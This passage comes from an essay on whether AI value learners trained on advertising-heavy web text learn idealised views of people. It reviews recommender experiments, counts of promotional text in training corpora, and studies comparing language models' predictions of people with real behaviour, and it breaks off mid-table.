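| Enjoyed reading it (1 to 7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
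| Felt better off for reading it (1 to 7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent (1 to 7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would pay for the service, per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

Participants said whether they would rather read the recommended article or one picked at random from a set of ten. Of those offered their predicted ideal article, 60% said they would prefer the random one. But the whole group read the recommended article anyway, and on average they rated their time as better spent than the other group did. A company that chose between the algorithms by counting clicks would have picked the other one.

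But the experiment may make ideal recommendations look better than they are. The researchers picked the ten articles partly because they produced large gaps between the two kinds of preference. In the training data, among people whose two recommendations would have differed, switching to the ideal article raised the ideal rating by about 15 points out of 100 and lowered the actual rating by only about 4. People might be less grateful for ideal recommendations when they have to give up more of what they want. Participants also read just one article each, and the question about payment was hypothetical. Their reports of being better off may partly reflect social desirability bias, since it is easier to say that personal finance tips improved one's life than that a paternity scandal did.

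Later work has tried harder to find out what people's ideals are. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) treats preferences as often formed through reflection, and uses conversation with a language model to help people reflect. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, studied 20 young American adults who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with unreliable sources. When asked to build a news feed for an invented person, they chose better sources than an engagement-maximising feed offered, and found the result more satisfying. The invented person was meant to reduce social desirability bias, but what people choose for somebody else may be closer to de Mooij's "desirable" than to what they want for themselves. Kim and colleagues also excluded people who showed no gap between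 stated and revealed preferences, so the study can't show how common such gaps are.

Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, tested a browser extension that asks people about their preferences while they watch YouTube Shorts and then adjusts the feed. Over ten days, content that participants wanted to see made up 49.3% of the feed and 58.7% of viewing time with these prompts, against 20.3% and 21.0% for a comparison group that had to start any changes themselves. There were only 15 participants, but the viewing times suggest that people did watch what they had asked for once the feed offered it. Earlier viewing records would have been a poor guide to those preferences, since people can't watch what they don't see. Participants with the prompts also revised their preferences 11.5 times on average, compared with 0.14 times in the other group, so a profile written years ago may no longer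 describe a person's ideals.

### Whose ideal is in the advertisement?

The participants in these studies stated or acted on their own ideals. The woman on the treadmill at sunrise represents one ideal that customers might hold, which a gym chose because it helps sell memberships. Many people may wish they walked more in the park, but no gym has a reason to show that.

The photograph is evidence about customers' ideals only to the extent that the gym would be less likely to use it if customers didn't hold those ideals. Suppose a learner starts with a 50% estimate that most members wish they trained at dawn. If they do, there is an 80% chance that the gym would use the picture, but there is still a 60% chance if they don't, because sunrises photograph well and the treadmills are empty at that hour. Seeing the photograph should then raise the learner's estimate from 50% to 57%. That is some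 evidence, consistent with the modest signs that advertisements follow what people say should be, but a single sincere diary could easily outweigh it.

Many advertisements don't appeal to ideals. A potato-chip maker profits when people eat another chip, including people who wish they wouldn't. A learner that treated all advertising as aspirational would record some temptations as ideals. It would then miss the distinction that matters most to Frankfurt's unwilling addict, between what he craves and what he wants to be moved by.

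Better evidence of an ideal would be what someone gives up for it when no one is watching. Milkman and colleagues mention a study in which a bank in the Philippines offered former clients accounts that helped them commit to saving. Women whose answers to hypothetical questions showed more impatience about the present were more likely to open one. They apparently knew their weakness and wanted protection from it. Neither their past spending nor an advertisement for the bank would have shown this.

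### Wants that advertising creates

An advertisement could also make its picture of people true by persuading them to adopt the ideal it shows. In *The Affluent Society* (1958), the economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued that much of modern production creates the wants it satisfies, partly through advertising and salesmanship. He called this the dependence effect. He thought that satisfying a want is a poor justification for producing goods if the want exists only because of the effort to sell them.

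Friedrich Hayek replied in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"* (1961). He granted that people living alone would want little beyond food, shelter and sex. Nobody would want literature if none had ever been written, but that doesn't make literature unimportant. He also argued that producers influence wants without determining them, because each competes with other producers and with everything else that shapes people's tastes.

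Hayek seems right that a want isn't discredited just because other people's efforts produced it. His point about competition is less reassuring, because competing influences can cancel out where they pull in different directions, but a slant they share remains, just as the shared error b remains in the average of many documents. Car makers, for example, compete over which car people want, but none of them pays to make people content without one. Galbraith's argument depends on advertising being powerful, and the evidence that it reshapes a society's values is thin.

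Their dispute is mostly about what follows from the facts, and more data about buyers wouldn't resolve it. If a campaign has persuaded the gym member to want dawn workouts, a system that serves present preferences should count that desire. A system that follows Railton should ask whether the member would still have the desire with full information, including information about the campaign. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would ask whether the campaign's influence was legitimate, but they concede that nobody has an obvious way to separate legitimate influence from illegitimate.

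### Errors on any view, and errors on some

Suppose instead that the campaign failed and the member has never cared about the time of day. An assistant that booked dawn classes because the gym's photograph showed a sunrise would serve neither the member's choices nor the member's ideals. It would also fail in its role as an assistant, since it would be promoting the gym's aims as the member's own. Mistaking a seller's ideal for a buyer's is therefore an error whether a value learner should learn wants or ideals.

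Using an ideal to predict conduct is also a mistake. Even an assistant devoted to the gym member's ideals has to know that the member now comes twice a month, because a plan that assumes five days a week will probably lead to missed classes. This error was small for the film renters and large for the gym member. Inferring an ideal from conduct fails too, since an empty chip bowl doesn't show that the guest is glad to have eaten the chips.

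Whether other outputs count as errors depends on what the system is meant to serve. If it has correctly learned that someone would click on the scandal story but wishes they preferred the finance tips, recommending either article is not a factual mistake. Adjusting the ideals it learned from media to be closer to people's recorded behaviour would look like a correction to someone who wants it to serve choices, but could look like damage to someone who wants it to serve ideals, because the adjustment would remove people's sincere wishes along with those that sellers invented.

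A developer can leave some of this question open by estimating separately what people will probably do and what they wish they did, and by tracking which sources support each estimate. Ordinary preference models don't do this, because they give each response a single score, and nobody can tell from that score alone how much came from a temptation and how much from an ideal. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale similarly criticize training on human feedback for treating deep moral commitments and surface preferences alike.

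## How much persuasive text training corpora contain

The second step in the argument is that training corpora contain a lot of persuasive and aspirational media. In the invented car market, advertisements made up 80% of the corpus by assumption. Researchers who have sorted real web text by type report much lower shares. In the most detailed count, about a fifth of the text comes from pages that mainly sell something or present an organisation or a person, and two well-known filters reduce that to less than a tenth.

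### Sorting 200 billion tokens

In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) started with 1.64 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use. Removing noisy pages and duplicates left 200 billion tokens. They sorted the remaining pages into 24 topics and, separately, into 24 formats, which describe a page's style, purpose and origin.

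A large language model, Llama-3.1-405B, labelled the format of a sample of pages using their text and web addresses. The team trained a much smaller classifier to reproduce these labels and ran it on the whole corpus. On the 79% of test pages where the large model was at least 75% confident, the classifier matched its label 91.8% of the time overall and 80.5% of the time for the worst format. Accuracy on more ambiguous pages is probably lower.

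They also measure agreement with a model rather than with people, who may not be a much better standard. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) presents a 24-trillion-token corpus with labels for the same formats. It reports a test in which six people labelled 1,150 pages by subject, format, depth of reasoning and educational level. Average agreement between any two people who labelled the same pages ranged from 0.38 to 0.54 on a variant of kappa. Each person agreed more with two language models than with the other people. The models may be more consistent, but they could also share a mistake, such as labelling a press release as journalism.

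The table gives Wettig and colleagues' figures for five formats that are largely persuasive or aspirational, then for three in which individuals often write about their own experiences. The last two columns each show the mix after a different quality filter, a classifier that decides which web pages enter a training corpus.

| Format | Cleaned corpus | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM filter |
|---|---|---|---|
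| Product pages | 11.5% | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Organisations' news, including press releases | 3.4% | 2.6% | 0.6% |
| Spam and advertisements | 2.2% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| Organisations' "about" pages | 1.7% | 1.4% | 0.3% |
| Personal "about" pages | 1.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| **These five together** | **19.9%** | **8.8%** | **5.5%** |
| Personal blogs | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% |
| Comment sections and forums | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
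| User reviews | 1.9% | 0.2% | 1.2% |

Marketing is a minority of this corpus, although product pages are its second-largest format. The 19.9% total includes some text that sells nothing, such as descriptions of university courses (counted as product pages), announcements by government agencies (counted as organisations' news) and pages with no apparent purpose (counted as spam). Counting tokens gives short pages little weight. If product pages are half as long as other pages on average, their 11.5% of the tokens would be about 21% of the pages. Tokens are probably the better measure, because a language model learns by predicting them one at a time.

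If advertisements made up 20% of the corpus instead of 80%, the learner in the car market that simply counts themes would estimate that 39% of buyers are adventure-minded, rather than 66%. The true figure was 30%. But a corpus's overall share of advertising may be a poor guide to what a model learns about a specific question. What it learns about why people buy hiking jackets depends mostly on text about hiking jackets, and shops may have written most of that text. Wettig and colleagues' topics are generally poor predictors of a page's format, but they are too broad to show whether shops wrote most of the text about a particular product. "Sports & Fitness", for example, covers match reports as well as jackets.

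### How much of a blog is self-presentation?

Personal blogs are the largest format, and Wettig and colleagues define them as written by an individual, typically about personal experiences and opinions. Most people who write for strangers presumably do some self-presentation. Persuasive and aspirational text would make up 43% of the cleaned corpus if every personal blog counted, and 28% if a third of them did.

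Neither figure measures how misleading the blogs are. A travel writer who depends on free hotel rooms and an anonymous patient describing a year of chemotherapy both write personal blogs, and the patient's blog may be a much better guide to what people want. Most bloggers, unlike the online daters, don't expect to meet their readers, so they may exaggerate more.

Reading and coding 400 randomly chosen blogs wouldn't take much work, and it would be enough to estimate the share that mainly show off someone's life to within about five percentage points. Getting the coders to agree on what counts as showing off might be harder, given how often the annotators for *Essential-Web v1.0* disagreed.

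### What quality filters remove

The FineWeb-Edu filter scores pages for educational value, and the DCLM filter scores them for resemblance to a reference collection that consists mostly of conversations with GPT-4. For each filter, Wettig and colleagues kept the highest-scoring 30 billion tokens or so, about 15% of the corpus, and counted the formats again.

Neither filter tests for persuasion, but both raise benchmark scores, which gives developers a reason to use them. In Wettig and colleagues' experiments, a small language model averaged 51.6% on nine tests after training on unfiltered text, 54.2% with FineWeb-Edu and 55.1% with the DCLM filter. The filters remove sales copy as a side effect, along with other kinds of text. FineWeb-Edu kept roughly 63% of the text in encyclopedia-style articles, 5% in product pages and only 2% in user reviews.

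Before filtering, the corpus contained about six times as much text from product pages as from user reviews. After FineWeb-Edu it contained about 20 times as much, and after the DCLM filter a little over twice as much. So although both filters removed most of the product pages, one made the balance between sellers and customers worse and the other improved it. A value learner that needed customers' reports to correct sellers' descriptions would be worse off after FineWeb-Edu than before. (Some reviews are covert advertisements, of course, and sincere ones have their own reporting bias.)

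The filters also change which topics the corpus covers. The FineWeb-Edu filter cut the share of text about family, friends and relationships from 4.8% to 1.3% and raised the share about science and technology from 4.1% to 15.8%. The DCLM filter left the share about relationships almost unchanged, at 4.4%, and roughly doubled the share about science and technology. It also increased the share of personal blogs, so the filtered corpus contains much less sales text but slightly more of any self-presentation in those blogs.

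Developers who choose the mix of formats directly can get a similar result. Wettig and colleagues trained 512 very small models on different mixes and used the results to predict which mix would do best on two benchmarks, one of general knowledge and one of common sense. The predicted best mix had 7.3% of its text in the five persuasive and aspirational formats and almost no user reviews. The medical dataset described in *Essential-Web v1.0* also excludes product pages, advertisements and organisations' news, along with comment sections, personal blogs and reviews. Those exclusions are sensible for teaching a model medicine, but a value learner would lose many patients' accounts of living with a treatment.

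A filter also selects pages within each format. When Wettig and colleagues copied a filter's mix of formats but picked the pages at random, they recovered only 33% of FineWeb-Edu's average improvement and 16% of the DCLM filter's. The product pages that get through are therefore unlikely to be typical. FineWeb-Edu presumably keeps the ones that read most like lessons, which may make it harder for a learner to recognise them as sales pitches.

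### How developers collect the text

How a corpus is collected can matter as much as any later filter. In *Know thy corpus!*, Sharoff (2020) ran a genre classifier on several corpora that developers had used for training, including ukWac, crawled from British websites, and OpenWebText, a public replication of the corpus behind OpenAI's GPT-2. OpenWebText contains pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted at least three times.

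Promotion made up 11.05% of ukWac but only 1.96% of OpenWebText. Sharoff attributes this to how pages were collected. A crawl like ukWac takes in any advertising and shopping pages it finds, whereas OpenWebText includes only pages that several people liked. The corpora also differ in country and period, so the collection method may not explain the whole gap. Some of the promotion in ukWac was aimed at search engines rather than human readers, including pages left over from a 2004 contest to rank first on Google for the nonsense phrase "nigritude ultramarine".

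Selecting pages by upvotes favors argumentative text, such as opinion columns and political blogs, which made up 42% of OpenWebText and 19% of ukWac. Reviews were less common in OpenWebText, at 2.8% compared with 5.2% in ukWac. The drop in promotion was larger, so OpenWebText had more reviews than promotion, while ukWac had about twice as much promotion as reviews. Upvotes also do little to filter out promotion that people enjoy or don't notice.

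The share of promotional text also varies between languages. *The Growing Gains and Pains of Iterative Web Corpora Crawling* (2026) reports that promotion makes up 12–20% of the Slovenian, Croatian and Bulgarian web corpora and less of the other South Slavic ones. In Bosnian, Macedonian and Montenegrin, over 70% of the texts are news. Collections of translated sentences may be more promotional, since businesses with foreign customers have more reason to pay for translation than diarists do. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) found that the most frequent phrases in its larger translated collections tended to concern hotels and legal notices.

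These corpora leave out much of the most obvious self-presentation. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) points out that Common Crawl doesn't include pages that require a login, so it omits a lot of social media. The 1.1% for personal "about" pages is therefore a poor guide to how much profile text a model would see if its developer had access to a social network.

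### Promotion under other labels

Wettig and colleagues' classifier assigns each page only its most prominent format. A sponsored article in a newspaper would probably count as a news article (9.0% of the corpus). A list of the ten best mattresses, from a site that earns a commission on each sale, would count as a "listicle" (3.1%). Under the team's definitions, a shop's catalogue is a content listing (7.9%), as are site maps and search results. Adding every listicle and content listing to the five formats would bring the total to 31%, which certainly overcounts those two categories but leaves out sponsored news.

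A page in the HPLT corpus can be labeled with more than one register, a type of text defined by its situation and purpose. "Informative persuasion" was the only label on 10.8% of the English data, and another 23.6% had several labels. The share with some persuasive purpose could therefore be between about 11% and 34%, or slightly more if some of the 2.5% without a label is persuasive too. These figures are approximate because the classifier that assigned the labels had an average score of 77% on a standard measure (F1) in the five languages used to train it.

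Annotators have trouble with the boundary too. TurkuNLP's *Description with intent to sell*, a guide to one kind of persuasive text, discusses a list of reasons why a company should have a website, written by a company that builds websites. The guide counts the list as selling, although it isn't exactly a product description. Under Wettig and colleagues' definitions, the same page might well be a listicle. Annotators could at least see who had written it. But if a hotel pays a blogger for a glowing review of a weekend stay and the page doesn't mention the payment, a classifier that sees only the text and the web address can't reliably tell the review from an unpaid one.

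### Captions and stock photographs

None of these audits covers images. Captioned image datasets such as LAION take most of their captions from "alt text", the description that a web page attaches to a picture for screen readers and search engines. Shops have a commercial reason to write this text carefully. A shop's caption for a photograph of a walker on a rainy ridge might give the jacket's brand, colour and waterproof rating without mentioning the rain.

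Stock photographs can be hard to identify as persuasive material, because they are taken before the photographer knows who will use them. A photograph of a smiling family at breakfast in a bright kitchen sells best if it suits a bank, a cereal maker and an estate agent equally well. Its caption may be an accurate list of search terms, with no product or slogan. A model trained on many such images and captions could learn that family breakfasts are bright and cheerful. An audit that searched only for sales language would miss these pictures, so it would have to record each image's source as well as its caption.

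### Press releases written by AI

Wettig and colleagues took their pages from a pool that Common Crawl gathered between 2013 and the end of 2022, so their figures describe the web almost entirely before ChatGPT. Public relations text has changed since then. In *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analysed 537,413 corporate press releases. They estimated that by September 2024, AI had written or substantially modified 23.8% of the text on one distribution service, Newswire, and about 16% on another, PR Newswire. The same method gave 2–3% for releases from before ChatGPT, which is its false positive rate. The estimates may also be too low, because the method is less reliable at detecting AI text that people have heavily edited, according to Scimex's *Nearly a quarter of corporate press releases are probably written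 by AI*.

Liang and colleagues thought that growth had levelled off by 2024, but it seems to have resumed. *Nearly 50% of press releases are now AI-written* (Aerts, 2026) reports that 48% of the releases on PR Newswire in June 2026 contained AI-generated text, about double the rate a year earlier. This figure counts releases with any AI text, so it isn't directly comparable with the earlier figure, which was a share of all text. Aerts was also writing for Pangram Labs, which makes the detector. Surveys of communications staff also suggest growth. The share using AI to help with press releases was 57% in PR Newswire's *57% of Comms Professionals Use AI to Craft Press Releases* (2025) and 70% in the 2026 survey of 1,016 people covered in Everything-PR's *PR Newswire Press Release Report* (2026).

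Language models could increase the amount of promotional text by making it cheaper to produce, though none of these figures measures that. They could also change what the text is evidence of. A press release by someone who knows the customers reflects that person's guess about what will appeal to them, while one drafted by a language model partly reflects earlier press releases. A later model that trains on the draft learns from the earlier model's guess. Stoltz and colleagues describe a tendency for models trained on AI-generated text to converge on the most common patterns. A correction that a developer estimated on human-written marketing might then not fit the newer text.

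Customers also write with AI. Liang and colleagues estimated that AI had written or substantially modified 17.7% of the text in complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau by August 2024. Complaints are an obvious choice for anchor data because they record what went wrong after the sale. The grievance is still the customer's own, but a model may have determined which parts of it the complaint emphasizes.

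### Corpora that nobody outside can count

All these counts come from open corpora, and none covers what the leading laboratories train on. *Essential-Web v1.0* reports that even developers who release their models' weights rarely disclose their training data, and that the field is becoming less transparent. Wettig and colleagues found only a brief mention in Meta's account of its Llama 3 models of a classifier used to reduce "over-represented" data. They also cite research that inferred the mixture of a private corpus from the rules a model uses to split text into tokens. That method seems better suited to telling English from Chinese, or prose from code, than to separating press releases from news.

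The share of persuasive text in a laboratory's corpus could be lower than 5.5% if the laboratory filters more strictly or buys a lot of books, or higher if it trains on social media or shopping data. A laboratory could measure its share by running the public classifier from Wettig and colleagues on a random sample of its corpus, and it could publish the figure without releasing any of the text.

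## Models' predictions of people compared with what people do

Outsiders can ask a finished model about people and compare its answers with human data, even though they can't count the persuasive text in a leading laboratory's corpus. This comparison is evidence about the third link, that learners learn the distortion. A model that describes people accurately either never learned the distortion or had it corrected by later training. If a model describes people as better than they are, persuasive media are one possible cause among several.

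### What counts as an idealised error

Researchers may ask a model to predict what a person will choose, to answer as a particular person would, or to make its own choice. Predictions and simulated answers can be wrong about people. A model's own choices are weaker evidence of such errors, because a model that always takes the better of two gambles may still correctly predict that people often don't.

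An idealised error consistently makes people look wiser, kinder, happier or more successful than they are in the data. Suppose 60% of people choose the better gamble in each of a hundred similar problems. If a model predicts 45% for one problem and 75% for the next, its errors are random, like the eᵢ in dᵢ = v + b + eᵢ. If it predicts 90% every time, its error is idealised. This error is part of b, so averaging over the problems doesn't remove it.

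Simulated people are also often too much alike. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) distinguishes simulations that vary too little but get the average right from those that also get the average wrong. In a game where players try to guess two-thirds of the average guess, simulated players reproduced the most common human guesses but made the rarer ones much less often than people did.

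A badly chosen question can also make a model look as if it idealises people. If 60% of people take the better of two gambles, the best guess about any one person is that they will take it. A model that always guesses this is right as often as possible, but its predictions describe people who never choose badly. Asking what share of people will take the better gamble avoids this problem.

### Early findings on gambles and personality tests

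*Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) compares models' predictions with people's choices in 9,831 problems, each offering two gambles. The standard rational rule is to take the gamble with the higher expected value, which is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step before predicting people's choices, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with this rule, while people's actual choices had a correlation of only 0.48. The pattern was similar when models estimated the share of people who would choose each gamble, so it can't be explained entirely by models having to give a single best guess for each problem.

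GPT-4o's predictions were still useful. Their correlation with people's choices was 0.61, compared with 0.48 for the expected-value rule alone, so the model apparently departed from the rule in some of the same cases as people. When Liu and colleagues asked it to predict monkeys' choices instead, its predictions were less rational and closer to what humans had chosen.

In a second task, models inferred a person's preferences from the set of objects the person chose. Across 47 choices, GPT-4o's inferences correlated at 0.97 with people's. Psychologists had already found that people assume others are rational when interpreting their choices. The models may therefore have learned what people believe about one another, which is easy to find in text, rather than how people behave.

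In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) gave models a 100-item personality questionnaire and varied how many items each prompt contained. When a prompt contained 20 items instead of one, GPT-4's scores moved towards the socially desirable end of all five traits, by an average of 1.20 human standard deviations. Its neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02 on a five-point scale. Telling the model that it was taking a personality test had about the same effect as showing it five items together. The model's bias seems to depend on signs in the prompt that it is being evaluated, much as people's does.

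These answers describe the model itself, but the same bias appears when a model answers as somebody else. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) had nine models answer as invented characters with known personality profiles. On ordinary rating scales, the answers were heavily biased towards socially desirable responses. When the models had to choose between two equally desirable statements, the bias shrank substantially and the answers still matched most of the intended profile. So the models could use the character profiles, and much of the bias came from the rating scale.

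A related error could mislead a value learner directly. In *PACIFIC* (2026), a model inferred users' personality traits from their stated preferences. It was always right about high scores on a trait, but right about low ones, such as a liking for routine over novelty, only 0% to 40% of the time. A model that answered "high" for everybody would do just as well on the high scores.

### Newer models' own choices

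Some newer models follow expected value almost perfectly on simple gambles. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 took a gamble 99.2% of the time when it was worth more than the sure alternative and 2.6% of the time when it was worth less. The older GPT-4o mini did so 82.9% and 53.6% of the time. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that all five models tested outscored 120 people in a card game where players learn by trial which decks pay off in the long run.

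Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, found a more mixed trend among models from 2023 and 2024. On six questions about preferences, such as attitudes to gains and losses, the larger and more advanced models answered more like people. Claude 3 Opus gave the typical human answer to four, and the older Claude 2 to one. On ten questions about beliefs, such as judgements of probability, the larger and more advanced models answered less like people and more rationally. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the rational answer to all ten, and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro to two.

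Many of these questions come from famous experiments, so a model may give the typical human answer because its training data described the experiment. A model's choices can also differ from its stated preferences. In the games studied in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), models earned more for themselves than their stated preferences would predict.

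### Digital twins

A digital twin is a model given detailed information about a real person and asked to answer as that person would. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran 19 new preregistered studies with 1,784 people who had already answered more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities and economic preferences. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article or apply for a job. GPT-4.1 then used each person's earlier answers to predict their answers to the new questions.

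The table compares these twins with versions that had less information. Accuracy is 1 minus the average error as a share of the scale's range, so a twin that answers 6 for someone who answered 5 on a seven-point scale scores 0.83. The correlation measures how well the twins' answers distinguish people who answer high from people who answer low.

| Basis of the answers | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
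|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| The model, told nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| The model, told 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| The model, told all the earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

People are probably hard to predict from questionnaires by any method. Even a conventional statistical model trained on up to 650 people's answers to the question being predicted had a correlation below 0.29. Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, didn't beat GPT-4.1's best result of 0.232.

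A low correlation across people is weak evidence of idealisation, since random error would also produce it. Shifts in the average answer are better evidence. The twins' averages differed from the human ones by about a third of a standard deviation, roughly the error expected from surveying ten people.

Several of the differences made the twins look better than their human counterparts. The twins were more likely to believe that people are fair and can be trusted, and more willing to pay taxes to improve healthcare for everyone. They reported using Netflix and TikTok less. They answered questions with right answers almost perfectly, and they did not show two well-documented habits of human shoppers, who can be swayed by adding an inferior option to a choice or by making one option the middle one. Their answers also correlated less with people's answers where social desirability was salient.

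Twins also viewed some uses of technology more favorably than people did. They accepted hiring by algorithm more readily and found targeted online advertising less intrusive. Peng and colleagues chose these examples from 31 broader comparisons and had not predicted which way any of them would go, so the overall pattern is only suggestive.

The human data in these studies are mostly survey answers, which are partly shaped by how people want to appear. If people understate how much they watch TikTok, the twins understated it even more, and the gap between the twins' answers and what people actually do would be wider than the measured gap.

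The twins' results also show why famous experiments are a poor test of whether a model can predict people. The twins showed a strong default effect, the tendency to stay with a preselected option, in a classic version of the experiment but not in a newly designed one. A developer who checked a model only against textbook findings could mistake its knowledge of those findings for an ability to predict human weaknesses.

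### Motives

In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) tested how models explain other people's behaviour. In their scenario, a doctor discovers that a colleague is billing an insurer for services nobody provided, and either keeps quiet or reports it to the clinic, the authorities or the press. Human participants in earlier studies had rated the doctor's possible motives on a six-point scale. When the doctor reported the fraud, four Claude models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, rated concern for others 0.59 to 1.59 points higher than people did. They rated self-interest 0.10 to 1.46 points lower and the wish to harm the colleague 0.08 to 1.71 points lower.

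Google's Gemma 4, which Wu and Shi studied in more detail, gave a doctor who kept quiet lower ratings than people did on every motive, including the good ones, so its ratings were not kinder in general. The model seems to have exaggerated the contrast between doing the right thing and failing to.

In a parallel scenario, people explained in their own words why an insurance employee had reported colleagues or stayed silent. Between 8.5% and 16.3% of them mentioned a wish to harm, embarrass or get back at the colleagues, compared with 0% to 1% of Gemma's answers. When the scenario included a grudge, the figure for Gemma rose to between 55% and 93%. Gemma could explain an act by spite, but hardly ever did unless the text supplied a reason. A value learner with the same limitation would probably do better with candid accounts than with polished ones that leave out the grudge.

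The doctor is invented, so the human ratings show only what people suspect, and people may be too suspicious. But an assistant that has to anticipate how colleagues will react to a report would need to know what they will suspect, even if they are wrong.

### What shoppers want

Product choice is closer to advertising. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) had 12 models choose between standard and premium versions of 100 products, in about 140,000 trials. Some prompts presented the purchase as a treat or an upgrade, and others as a routine replacement. Every model chose the premium version more often with the treat or upgrade prompts, on average more than twice as often. Earlier research and theory suggest that people's choices shift in the same direction.

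In theory, people's choices shift because they care more about quality and less about price when buying a treat. Only 26% of model-prompt combinations showed both changes, so most models reached the human-looking result in some other way. A learner that assumed the human explanation would misjudge how those models respond to a price rise.

When the prompt gave no setting, the models' choices were much closer to their choices for treats than to their choices for routine purchases. If most jam buyers are replacing an empty jar, this default would idealise shopping, and models could plausibly learn it from product pages. But the models were choosing for themselves, and the study took its human pattern from earlier research instead of purchase records. Receipts from a shop that sells both jams would show how often people pay for the better one.

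Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Growth First, Care Second?*, found another leaning that resembles that of aspirational media. Three models given 5,728 dilemmas from Reddit's advice forums consistently favoured options associated with exploration and growth over those associated with kindness and connection. This leaning in the models' advice would be a mistake about people only if those who posted the dilemmas wanted connection more than the models' choices imply.

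### Predicting the results of experiments

The best evidence that models understand people comes from studies in which they predict the results of experiments. *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar and colleagues, Nature, 2026) collected 70 preregistered survey experiments with 119,330 American participants. In each experiment, different groups saw different material, and the treatment effect was the difference between their average answers. GPT-4 simulated each group's answers. The effects calculated from its simulations correlated strongly with the 469 real effects and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. An earlier version of the study, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), reported a correlation of 0.85 for a slightly different set of effects.

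The correlations stayed high for experiments that nobody had published or posted by the model's training cutoff, so memory of the findings doesn't explain the result. In a second collection, of 15 very large studies, the correlations were lower but still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

In other studies, too, GPT-4 has been good at predicting how people behave. *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4's forecasts of one large experiment correlated at 0.89 with the results, compared with 0.87 for 119 human experts. GPT-4 did worse on interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. *The AI interviewer* cites a replication of 154 psychology experiments in which GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions.

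A model can forecast experiments this well and still idealise people because a treatment effect is a difference between two groups. An error that raises the predictions for both groups equally cancels out, as a shared multiplier did in the comparison of two countries' advertisements.

Suppose a message raises the share of households choosing a green electricity tariff from 40% to 45%. A model that overestimates how public-spirited people are predicts a rise from 70% to 80%, which is the right direction but double the real effect. Ashokkumar and colleagues found that GPT-4 systematically overestimated effect sizes. If the model in this example doubled every effect, its predicted effects would correlate perfectly with the real ones, even though it overestimated the share of households that wanted the tariff by at least 30 percentage points. A value learner would usually need to know what share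 of people want something, not only how that share responds to a message.

Averages also hide the differences between people that the digital twins mostly missed. A model can predict that a message will work on the public without being able to predict whom it will work on. Peng and colleagues make a similar point about an earlier study of digital twins that reported much higher correlations. That study calculated correlations across questions for each person, rather than across people for each question. Some statements get more agreement than others from nearly everyone, so a twin can do well on that measure while capturing little about the individual.

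A model can predict people's actions accurately without understanding their motives. Shrestha, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Infer Human Actions and Motives?*, found that leading models predicted players' moves in one game almost as accurately as people did. But the models, unlike people, neither became more accurate over repeated rounds nor applied what a player's moves revealed about motives, such as greed or caution, to a different game. A value learner has to make this kind of transfer, inferring what someone would want in one setting from what they did in another.

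### Post-training as a rival explanation

Post-training is the stage after pretraining in which developers teach a model to be helpful, honest and polite. It could produce a flattering picture of people even if the corpus contained no advertisements. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) warns that post-training can systematically push a model's answers away from the actual range of human behaviour, and *PACIFIC* attributes the missed low scores to it. Peng and colleagues name the training corpus, human feedback and the instructions companies add to prompts as possible sources of the twins' opinions, but do not decide between them.

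One way to test whether flattering predictions of people come from pretraining text or from post-training is to put the same questions to a base model, which has had only pretraining, and to the post-trained model built from it. If only the post-trained model's predictions were too flattering, pretraining text would be an unlikely cause. If both models' predictions were, post-training couldn't be the whole cause. The comparison is imperfect because a base model continues documents instead of following instructions, so it might describe people differently just because the prompt looks like a forum post and not like a survey.

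Wu and Shi approached the problem by looking inside Gemma after post-training. They trained linear probes, simple statistical tools that read a concept from a model's internal activity, to detect each motive in texts that stated it outright. They then compared the internal reading with the rating the model gave, on a scale where 1 is the level found in texts that state the motive and 0 the level in texts that state its opposite. These are the results for a doctor who reported the fraud within the clinic:

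| Motive | Internal reading | Rating given |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 |
| Concern for others | 0.05 | 0.79 |
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 |
| Intent to harm | 0.10 | −0.02 |

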